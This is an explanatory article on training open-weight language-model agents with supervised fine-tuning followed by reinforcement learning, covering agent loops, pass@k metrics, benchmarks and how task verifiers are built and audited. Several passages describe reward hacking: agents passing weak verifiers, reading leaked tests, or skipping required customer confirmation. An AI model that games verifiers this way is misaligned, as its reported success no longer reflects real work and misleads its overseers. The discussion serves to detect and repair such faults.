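# Eliciting agency in open-weight language models by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning

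## The two training stages and what counts as agency

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Developers often train such a model in two further stages so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce recorded attempts at tasks, which may come from people or from a stronger model. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The result is an agent, which is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a search engine and responding to what they return.

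It is often hard to tell how much each training stage contributed to the final behaviour, partly because a model can be called open without its training data being released. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the formal open-source definition. A developer can therefore have all the weights of a starting model without knowing whether its maker already trained it on agent tasks.

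### The agent loop

A language model only reads text and produces more of it, in word-fragments called tokens. Everything else an agent does depends on the harness, the program around the model. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes the loop that the harness runs. The harness gives the model the task and a description of each available tool. The model writes some reasoning, then a request in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when it reaches a limit on time or steps.

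The environment is whatever the tools act on, such as a sandboxed computer, a code repository or a search engine. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) formalizes this. At step *t* the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives only a partial observation $o_t$. An agent at a command line, for instance, sees the output of the commands it has run but not the whole disk. Its action $a_t$ is either plain text, which leaves the environment unchanged, or a tool call, which may fetch information or change the environment. The next state depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$. Ordinary chatbot training is the special case with one prompt, one response and no further state.

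A verifier scores the outcome. In Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible computer environment), tests that check completion, and a reference solution showing that the task is possible, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Verifiers of this kind are fast and consistent, but they check end states. The verifier in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, compares the final database with the correct one and looks for required facts in the agent's replies. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent could pass after processing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's rules require.

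### Planning, tool use and self-correction in one attempt

Surveys list different agentic abilities. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) names planning, tool use and memory as the core, and Zhang and colleagues add reasoning, self-improvement and perception. The definition here is narrower and covers only behaviours that an observer can look for in a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task. Planning means breaking a goal into steps and acting on them. Tool use means calling a suitable tool with valid arguments and using the result. Self-correction means detecting and fixing errors in one's own work. "Agency" is shorthand for these measurable behaviours in pursuit of a task, and implies nothing about wants or consciousness.

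In the short invented trajectory below, the task is to count the 2025 orders in `orders.csv` and write the number to `answer.txt`.

| Line | Origin | Content | Behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Check the columns, count the 2025 rows, then write the number to `answer.txt`. | Planning |
| 2 | Model | Runs `head -n 2 orders.csv` | Tool use |
| 3 | Tool | `id;date;amount` and `1;14/02/2025;30.00` | |
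| 4 | Model | Runs a script that loads the file as comma-separated and counts dates ending in 2025 | Tool use, with a mistake |
| 5 | Tool | `KeyError: 'date'` | |
| 6 | Model | The file uses semicolons, so the script found no date column. Reload with that separator. | Self-correction (diagnosis) |
| 7 | Model | Runs the script again with the semicolon separator | Self-correction (repair), tool use |
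| 8 | Tool | `412` | |
| 9 | Model | Runs `echo 412 > answer.txt; cat answer.txt` | Tool use, completing the plan |
| 10 | Tool | `412` | |
| 11 | Model | The file now contains the count, 412. | |

Line 1 counts as planning because lines 2, 7 and 9 carry it out. If line 7 had rerun the same faulty script, line 6 would only have described a correction. The verifier only compares the number in `answer.txt` with the correct answer, so a lucky guess of 412 would earn the same score. A rising success rate therefore does not by itself show that planning or self-correction improved.

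### Copying a teacher and scoring the model's own attempts

SFT turns trajectories like this one into a loss, a number that training pushes down. Let *x* be the task, let $y_1, \dots, y_N$ be the tokens of the demonstration, and let $m_i$ equal 1 if token *i* belongs to the agent (its reasoning or its tool calls) and 0 if a tool returned it. For one demonstration the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

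where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each possible next token. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to what the demonstrator did next.

In the example, lines 3, 5, 8 and 10 have $m_i = 0$. Lambert's lecture explains that these lines are masked because the model must not learn to predict the external system. The model still reads the masked lines, so it learns to write the repair in line 6 after reading the error in line 5. Unless the developer also masks line 4, which contains the mistake, training with the plain loss makes the model more likely to write both the mistake and the repair.

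The aim of RL fits on one line:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right].$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to maximize the average score *R* of the model's own attempts $\tau$. *R* is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Zhang and colleagues give a more general version that adds up rewards from individual steps, with less weight on later ones.

SFT gives the model a target for every token, but only in situations the demonstrator encountered. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting weakness, long known from robotics and other imitation learning. A small error puts the agent in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to err again, so errors compound. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step and no ability to recover would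 complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

In RL, the model trains on situations that its own actions produce, including its mistakes, so an attempt that recovers from an error can score higher than one that repeats it. But the score only grades what the model did, without showing it a better action. If every attempt at a task fails, a pass-or-fail score gives the model no way to distinguish good steps from bad ones. This is a major reason to run SFT first, as a "cold start" that makes some early successes likely.

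Jiang and colleagues also review a result that connects the two objectives. SFT has the same gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) as RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for an output that exactly matches the demonstration and zero for any other output. The reward is largest where the model finds the demonstration least likely. An equally good solution that is worded differently gets zero reward, though a verifier that runs tests would accept both.

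The stages also require different resources. Sang and colleagues argue that complete human demonstrations of long tasks, such as researching and writing a report, are prohibitively expensive to collect and often infeasible. RL avoids that expense but needs working environments and reliable verifiers, which Lambert's lecture identifies as the bottleneck.

### Counting successes: pass@k and pass^k

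An agent's output involves chance, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Researchers therefore run each task several times and report either pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k. When *k* = 1, both equal ordinary accuracy.

The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Run *n* attempts at a task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the *c* successes. Then, averaging over tasks,

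$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at one task, and *k* is 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three attempts, 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. Pass@3 is then 1 − 4/120, or about 97%, while pass^3 is 20/120, or about 17%, so the same agent can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable depending on which number a paper reports.

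Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead of counting gives a biased estimate. In the example, where the observed rate is 0.6, the formula gives 94%.

Real agents show the same spread. Codex, the code-writing model in Chen and colleagues' paper, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. In the retail half of τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the rate of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. If every attempt had independently had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent or unsuccessful on others.

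Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Comparisons that ignore temperature can mislead, which matters in the dispute over whether RL adds abilities or makes existing ones appear more often.

### The main benchmarks

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and an agent passes a task when its code change satisfies the project's tests. Terminal-Bench covers whole jobs at a command line, such as compiling software, configuring a system or training a model. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-question school contest with whole-number answers, so it tests reasoning more than interaction.

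How much a training stage appears to help can depend on the benchmark. In his lecture, Lambert reports that RL after SFT raised the score of NVIDIA's open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra from 34.5 to 44.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but only from 63.5 to 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. Version 1.0 had 80 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks*. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, has 89 (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of those 89 tasks, including one whose instructions asked for one database language while its tests expected another (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that the repairs raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents.

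Version 3.0 was a much bigger change. In Terminal-Bench's release results, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0 with the same harness. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, fixed nineteen and set a uniform eight-hour time limit. It says these changes require new runs.

A score of this kind depends on the harness as well as the model. When Buchanan and colleagues kept the OpenAI model fixed and changed the harness, accuracy on version 2.1 dropped by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so they attribute the drop to time running out rather than a loss of capability.

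### A short history

Early language-model agents relied on prompting alone. ReAct (October 2022) had a model alternate written reasoning with tool calls, the pattern that agents still follow. In 2023 researchers turned to fine-tuning. Toolformer trained a model on tool calls inserted into ordinary text, keeping only the calls whose results helped predict the text that followed, while projects such as FireAct trained open models on trajectories from GPT-4. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that, according to Sang and colleagues, showed that rewards for final outcomes were enough to train reasoning and planning without step-by-step supervision. RL with tools followed. OpenAI's o3 called tools in the middle of its reasoning, and Moonshot AI trained its open-weight Kimi K2 with large numbers of synthetic tool-use trajectories and several stages of RL. Training has since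 grown much larger in scale. Lambert reports in a lecture that training Kimi K3, released in July 2026, involved more than 51 million sandboxes.

### Open-weight agents in December 2026

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on December 3 by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177. He used a general capability index, not a test of agents. Epoch AI, using another general index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

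The gap nearly disappears on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Moonshot's Kimi team reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, and the team attributes the model's gains to RL across hundreds of domains at once.

Open-weight models look weaker on other tests. Agent Arena ranks models by signals from real users' sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models there but 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses 70 workflows drawn from scientists' own research, the open-weight GLM 5.3 scored 8.1% and the older Kimi K3 scored 7.1%, compared with 30.0% for Claude Opus 5. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, also found that open models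 lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Near-parity on a well-known public benchmark therefore probably overstates how close open-weight agents are to closed ones on unfamiliar work.

The leading models are also far larger than most developers can train. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. Lambert's lecture describes a more attainable agent, TMax-9B, which dates from 2026, has nine billion parameters and scores 27.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A standard RL run for the project took two to three days on eight multi-GPU machines, and the sandboxes for one run of the 9B model cost about $3,150 more.

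## Deciding whether the starting model needs both stages

Before starting a run of that size, a developer can run the starting model several times on each of a few hundred training tasks and count how often it succeeds, to check whether RL has anything to learn from. This takes little compute by comparison. Eight attempts at each of 300 tasks make 2,400 attempts, while the 500-step runs in *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind TMax-9B, each used at least 128,000. The count helps the developer choose between SFT followed by RL, RL alone, and SFT alone.

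### When a group of attempts is informative

Many RL methods for language-model agents compare several attempts at the same task. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of a group of attempts as the baseline. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the baseline, and GRPO usually divides this difference by the spread of scores in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

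Suppose one of eight attempts passes. The average score is 0.125, so before any division the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed one has −0.125. The model shifts towards what the successful attempt did. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

If the model passes a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *G* attempts include at least one pass and at least one failure is

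$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}.$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt passes and the chance that every attempt fails.

| Success rate on the task | Mixed outcomes with 8 attempts | Mixed outcomes with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |
| 99% | 8% | 28% |

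Going from 8 attempts per task to 32 makes a hard task much more likely to produce a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, but it uses four times as much compute per task. With a budget of 256 attempts and a 1% success rate, 32 groups of eight contain about 2.5 mixed groups on average, while eight groups of 32 contain about 2.2. At a 20% success rate, the averages are about 27 and 8. Larger groups therefore do not yield more usable tasks from the same number of attempts. Ivison and colleagues chose groups of 32 mainly because larger groups made training less likely to collapse in early experiments.

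Their program discards groups in which every attempt has the same score and keeps sampling until the batch is full, so RL from a weak start needs more attempts but is still possible. At a 1% success rate and eight attempts per group, the program would need to run about 13 groups to get one usable group. At 20%, it would need about 1.2. In the TMax-9B run, roughly 40% of groups contained no success, and training still worked. Tasks that are too easy also waste attempts. By the end of training on Endless Terminals, an easier task set, the model solved so many tasks on every attempt that each step took seven times the minimum number of attempts.

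### Getting the measurement right

An average success rate can mislead, because the formula applies to each task separately. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task gives mixed outcomes in 57% of groups of eight attempts. A model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average but gives no mixed groups. The share of tasks with mixed outcomes is therefore the number to record. It is also more reliable than the result for any single task, because a model with a 20% success rate on a task still fails all eight attempts 17% of the time.

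The formula applies to pass-or-fail scores. If the verifier gives partial credit, scores within a group differ more often, and RL may have a training signal even when no attempt fully succeeds.

The sampling should use the same harness as the planned training. On Terminal-Bench Lite, a 100-task set designed as a quicker stand-in for Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 49.4% in TMax's own harness, 37.9% in the Terminus-2 harness and 29.0% in the OpenHands harness. Terminus-2 requires the model to send raw keystrokes, which Ivison and colleagues consider especially hard for small models. A poor result may therefore come from the harness, and changing the harness takes less work than adding a training stage.

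The sampling temperature matters too. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about long videos by calling a tool that examines chosen segments. After SFT but before RL, the model's output was well-formed when it always picked the most likely token. At the temperature planned for RL, only 30% of its attempts contained a properly closed answer block. They advise measuring both the format and the rate of tool calls at the training temperature before starting RL.

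### One 8B model with and without each stage

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), from the large academic collaboration OpenThoughts-Agent, compared the recipes on one starting model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-8B. SFT used recorded attempts by a stronger model, GLM-4.7, at synthetic bug-fixing tasks. RL used short programming problems with automatic tests, a pass-or-fail score and eight attempts per problem. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

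| Training | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| RL alone | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| SFT alone | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 21.7 |

RL added 6.6 points after SFT but only 0.9 without it. This matches the calculation above for a model that almost never succeeds. RL alone raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score by 6.5 points, but the model lost most of its small score on SWE-bench Verified. The RL stage was short, so a longer run without SFT might have achieved more. The main run made 48 updates from about 25,000 attempts, a fifth of TMax's minimum.

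The gain from adding RL to SFT is larger than the noise between runs. Three nearly identical runs averaged 19.7, 21.2 and 21.7, and even the lowest is 4.6 points above SFT alone. However, the gain depended heavily on the RL tasks, and a second stage on poorly chosen tasks can add almost nothing. Raoof and colleagues tried eight task sources from the same SFT checkpoint, and the table reports the best. Training on five of the eight gave scores within about a point of that checkpoint's.

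More demonstrations can also substitute for RL, at least on average. SFT on 10,000 examples followed by RL averaged 27.9 across seven benchmarks, and SFT on 100,000 examples without RL averaged 27.4. Repeated runs varied by about two points, which is much more than this difference. But the model with more SFT did better on the full SWE-bench Verified (38.9 to 31.9), while the model with RL did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (13.5 to 10.9).

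SFT alone also used more GPU-hours than a smaller SFT run followed by RL. The RL run took about 46 hours on 24 A100 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, and the smaller SFT run added a few hundred. SFT alone, on 100,000 examples, took about 30 hours on 96 newer GH200 chips, or nearly 2,900 GPU-hours. These figures leave out generating demonstrations and running sandboxes, which could widen the gap or reverse it.

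Raoof and colleagues also conclude that "undertrained" SFT models benefit more from RL, citing a 2025 paper by Kang and colleagues on how high SFT scores can mislead. Their published comparison does not test this directly, because it includes RL from only two starting points, Qwen3-8B itself and the lightly fine-tuned checkpoint. Of the two, the fine-tuned checkpoint gained more. A direct test would also run RL from the model trained on 100,000 examples and compare the gains.

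Yang and colleagues report one case that supports the same conclusion. They added more tool-calling examples to their SFT data, which raised the model's score on a video benchmark from 61.3 to 62.3, but the model made no tool calls during the RL that followed. A better score after SFT therefore does not guarantee a better start for RL. The case does not show that less SFT is generally better, because the change affected the mix of examples as well as the amount, and Yang and colleagues offer three possible explanations without distinguishing between them.

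### Qwen 3 gained from more SFT, but Qwen 3.5 did not

In TMax, the value of SFT changed between two generations of the same model family. Qwen 3 8B followed the usual pattern, with its score on Terminal-Bench Lite rising from 5.0% to 9.1% after SFT and to 17.8% after RL. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its score rose from 1.1% to 5.3% after SFT and to 6.4% after RL, though the gain from RL is within the margin of error.

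Ivison and colleagues skipped SFT for Qwen 3.5 9B because the data they tried did not help. They tested two SFT datasets on both models: their own set of about 16,500 attempts by Qwen 3.6 27B, and a set of about 327,000 examples that combined those attempts with four earlier public datasets. The table gives Terminal-Bench Lite scores with standard errors. These scores differ slightly from those quoted elsewhere because they come from an earlier version of the harness.

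| Starting model | No further SFT | TMax's SFT set | Larger SFT mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.3 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 0.1 | 16.4 ± 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41.9 ± 2.7 | 35.5 ± 4.5 | 31.3 ± 3.5 |

The larger mix raised the weaker model's score by about nine points and lowered the stronger one's by about ten. The six-point drop with TMax's own set could be noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, neither set clearly changed Qwen 3.5's score.

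Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop after training on the larger mix to weak teachers, since some of its demonstrations came from older models. That explanation fits their own set less well, because its teacher, Qwen 3.6 27B, scores 74.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite, far above the 9B model. Following earlier work, they also kept unsuccessful attempts, which make up about half of that set. Imitating failures might do more harm to a model that already succeeds fairly often, but they did not test this.

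RL alone raised Qwen 3.5 9B from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, and from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Terminal-Bench Lite gain may be slightly overstated, because the checkpoint was chosen for having the highest score on that benchmark. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 gain does not have this problem.

"No SFT" here means no *further* SFT. Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen 3.5 before releasing it, and announced the series under the title "Towards native multimodal agents". The TMax result is therefore weak evidence about whether a raw base model can go straight to RL. The relevant question is how much successful tool use the starting model already shows, which post-training alone doesn't guarantee. Alibaba had also post-trained Qwen 3 8B, for conversation and reasoning, but it solved only one in twenty Terminal-Bench Lite tasks.

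Some of that ability can come from pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares base models pretrained with and without examples of agentic work. After the same cold start, the model pretrained with those examples trained more stably in RL and reached a higher level.

TMax would settle more if it reported an RL-only run for Qwen 3 8B and a run of SFT followed by RL for Qwen 3.5. The drop after SFT does not prove that the two-stage recipe would have ended lower, because SFT could lower a model's score and still help it improve more during RL. Other developers have kept the SFT stage for Qwen 3.5. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes an agent built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model that was trained with SFT on tool use before RL, mainly to make its tool calls correctly formatted.

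### How RL fails when the start is too weak

RL without prior supervised fine-tuning tends to fail on a weak starting model, either because the harness cannot parse the model's output or because the model stops calling tools.

When Yang and colleagues tried RL on Qwen3-VL-8B before SFT, the model failed to produce attempts that the program could parse, so RL had no basis for rewarding good tool calls. The model could already call tools in its usual way, but it had not been trained to request several video segments in a single turn, as their system required. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that delegates work to other agents and tools. Most early attempts ended in parsing or execution errors, and the model then drifted towards answering directly without tools during training.

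Strict output formats raise this risk. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to translate engineering requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. The model must write its formula in a set JSON structure, and an answer that the program cannot parse scores zero however good the reasoning. Before training, the model got the formula's structure right for only 11% of the English requirements. Ye and colleagues therefore used SFT to establish the format before starting RL.

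The loss of tool calls is harder to notice because the score can rise while it happens. In *ImagineAgent*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to identify what people in photographs are doing with objects, using tools that crop images, look up information or generate other views of the scene. When they first tried RL without SFT, the model called tools less and less often. Yet when they compared training stages, RL alone raised average detection precision from 18.5 to 24.5. SFT alone reached 27.2, and both stages together reached 36.8. The combined gain of 18.3 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains, although the combined model also trained for more steps.

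Other projects also report models making little use of their tools. In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), a model trained by RL alone on search tasks eventually stopped searching and guessed the answer in a single turn. *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026), on detecting unusual events in video, describes a base model that rarely called the cropping tool and could not interpret the extra frames when it did.

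SFT does not always prevent this. Yang and colleagues saw tool calls fall from 2.5 per attempt to zero within seven steps of ordinary GRPO, even after a cold start. The model could answer many of the questions from the overview frames it received at the start, so calling a tool brought no extra reward. In that situation the tasks or the reward need to change, and more demonstrations may not help. The content of the demonstrations also matters. *ASTER* (2026) found that cold starts dominated by short attempts with few tool calls did no better than direct RL. A related failure after SFT is interaction collapse, in which the model stops using tools and reasons at length internally instead.

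### A decision rule

The sampling run should therefore record the share of attempts that the harness can parse, the share that make useful tool calls, and the share of tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

| Result of sampling | Next step |
|---|---|
| The harness cannot parse many of the attempts | Try a simpler harness or tool format. If that fails, use SFT to teach the format. |
| The model rarely calls tools | Check whether the tasks need them. If they do, use SFT on attempts that use tools well. If not, change the tasks or the reward. |
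| Tool calls work, but nearly every task fails every time | Add easier tasks. If few groups are still mixed, use SFT before RL. |
| Tool calls work and many tasks have mixed outcomes | Start with RL, and treat further SFT as an option to test. |
| Nearly every task succeeds every time | Find harder tasks before training further. |

These experiments don't show how many mixed tasks are enough. One third is a reasonable working threshold, because at that share a program that discards uniform groups must run about three groups to get one it can use. If fewer tasks are mixed, SFT will often take less compute than the wasted attempts, provided good demonstrations are available.

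A low benchmark score alone is not a reason to add SFT. Qwen 3.5 2B solved only 7.1% of Terminal-Bench Lite tasks before training, not far above Qwen 3 8B, but 18.2% after RL alone. The model's success rate on the training tasks matters more, though it changes during training. A model that learns from the few tasks it can sometimes solve may begin to solve others, so its initial success rate can underestimate what RL will achieve.

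The rule also rests mostly on comparisons using Qwen models with nine billion parameters or fewer, and Raoof and colleagues say they do not know whether their RL recipe would work at 32 billion. Sampling can show whether RL has something to learn from, but not whether a particular SFT set would improve the final agent. To find that out, a developer has to run short RL trials from the model with and without SFT and compare the resulting agents.

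## Building the tasks and the checks that score them

The sampling run and the RL that follows need many tasks, each with an automated check. Real command-line work is scarce and often proprietary, so many projects have a language model write the tasks. RL reinforces whatever passes the checks, so faults in them matter a great deal.

### The parts of a task

A trainable task has much the same parts as a Terminal-Bench task: an instruction, a sandbox, a hidden verifier and, often, a reference solution. The table shows these parts for an invented task.

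| Part | Purpose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | States what the agent must achieve | Write `filter.py`, a program that removes malicious requests from a web log and keeps the legitimate ones. |
| Sandbox | Supplies files and software, and isolates the agent's actions | A container with Python and a sample log |
| Hidden verifier | Scores the result | Runs `filter.py` on 50 malicious and 50 legitimate requests that the agent has not seen. The attempt passes only if the program removes all of the first group and keeps all of the second. |
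| Reference solution | Shows that the task is possible | A working `filter.py` |

The agent must not be able to read the test requests, or it could write a program that removes exactly those 50. Before training, the developer can also use a reference solution to test the verifier, which should accept that solution and reject a sandbox in which nobody has done any work.

### Sampling tasks along nine axes

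Ivison and colleagues built a pipeline to generate TMax-13K, the set of 13,565 tasks used to train TMax-9B, in bulk. For each task, the pipeline picks a value on each of nine axes. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model, then writes an instruction, a container definition, source files and tests to match those values. The last column shows values that could have produced the log-filter task.

| Axis | Options | Log-filter example |
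|---|---|---|
| Domain | 9 | Security |
| Skill type | 4–7 per domain | Web security |
| Primitive skills | 3–5 drawn from 20–40 per domain | Parsing logs, matching patterns, decoding addresses |
| Persona (who is asking) | 6–18 per domain | Engineer responding to an attack |
| Programming language | 8 | Python |
| Task complexity | 4 | Moderate |
| Command complexity | 3 | Shell commands and code |
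| Fixture (type of material supplied) | 7 | Text only |
| Verifier | 5 | One set of inputs to reject and one to accept |

The last five axes alone allow 3,360 combinations, so the pipeline can produce thousands of tasks without repeating a specification. Some fixtures are images, recordings or compiled programs. The agent reads only text, so it has to examine these with command-line tools, for example by running a transcription program on a recording.

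The pipeline controls difficulty directly along two axes. Task complexity ranges from a few shell commands to workflows of 30 to 60 commands, and command complexity ranges from shell commands alone to a mix of commands, code and system services. By default, the pipeline samples evenly across the levels. Ivison and colleagues wanted to avoid a common problem with generated task sets, where current models solve most tasks trivially or not at all.

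The verifier also affects difficulty. Older task sets often require the output to match a stored text exactly. TMax adds four "graded" kinds of verifier, whose pass mark a developer can adjust. One requires a measurement to reach a threshold, such as a program running at least 1.3 times as fast as before. Another runs the agent's program on random inputs and compares its outputs with a reference program's. A third sends real network requests to a service the agent set up. The fourth is the reject-and-accept test in the example, which includes inputs the filter must accept because a filter that removes everything would pass a test made only of inputs to reject.

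To measure the difficulty, Ivison and colleagues gave the smaller Gemini 3 Flash eight attempts at each of 250 tasks. It solved 49% of the tasks on an average attempt and 60% at least once. The 40% it never solved could be very hard or broken, and these results don't show which. Earlier projects had a strong model solve each task to prove that the task was solvable. Ivison and colleagues skipped that expensive step and relied on their RL program to discard groups in which every attempt fails, so impossible tasks still use up attempts during training.

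### Auditing and repairing the checks

The first version of the set had 14,601 tasks, and most of them were faulty. Ivison and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol give each task one label, and it labeled only 7.7% as free of faults. It labeled 76.4% as having verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 10.9% as leaking the answer or the tests into the sandbox.

| Label | What it would mean for the log filter | Share | Outcome |
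|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier too weak | The tests contain only malicious requests, so a program that deletes every line passes. | 76.4% | 10,990 of 11,160 repaired |
| Answer leak | The test requests are in a folder that the agent can open. | 10.9% | 1,018 of 1,592 repaired |
| Instruction and verifier conflict | The instruction asks for one output format and the tests expect another. | 3.0% | 432 of 441 repaired |
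| Instruction and environment conflict | The log that the instruction names does not exist. | 1.2% | All 177 dropped |
| Ambiguous or other fault | "Malicious" could mean several things. | 0.7% | All 106 dropped |
| No fault | | 7.7% | All 1,125 kept |

GPT 5.6 Sol then received each repairable task with its label and wrote a stricter verifier or removed the leaked material. It repaired 64% of the tasks with leaks, compared with 98% of those with the other two faults. Repaired tasks make up 92% of the final set.

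Ivison and colleagues checked that the repaired containers could be built but did not rerun the audit, so the number of remaining faults is unknown. Each task was given only one label, so a task labelled as having a weak verifier could also have leaked its answer without the leak being counted. The percentages are based on one model's judgments, which makes them better evidence that faults were common than of the exact rate.

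The repairs improved training. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 49.4 on Terminal-Bench Lite before RL, 59.8 after RL on the unrepaired tasks and 65.6 after RL on the final set. The 5.8-point difference between the two RL scores is about twice its standard error. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model trained on the final set scored only 2.3 points higher, which is within the margin of error. These error estimates come from testing each trained model three times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

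Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped by making the model less likely to rely on shortcuts. The faulty tasks still produced nearly two thirds of the total gain, which is perhaps more surprising. A likely reason is that a weak verifier still gives useful scores as long as the model makes honest attempts, since an attempt that completes most of the task is more likely to pass than one that completes none of it. The scores become less useful if the model learns to exploit gaps in the verifier, a problem discussed in a later section.

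### Difficulty and balance did not predict the result

The nine-axis design was meant to make the tasks varied and hard. Ivison and colleagues measured variety with a balance score,

$$\text{balance} = \frac{e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tasks in domain *i* and *N* is the number of domains, here nine. The numerator can be read as the effective number of domains. TMax-13K scores 0.997, or almost nine effective domains. SWE-Smith, a large set of bug-fixing tasks, scores 0.146, or about 1.3.

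They then trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 13 task sets with the same RL recipe. The table shows the six for which they also reported difficulty and balance.

| Task set | Gemini 3 Flash success rate | Domain balance | Terminal-Bench Lite after RL | Terminal-Bench 2.1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
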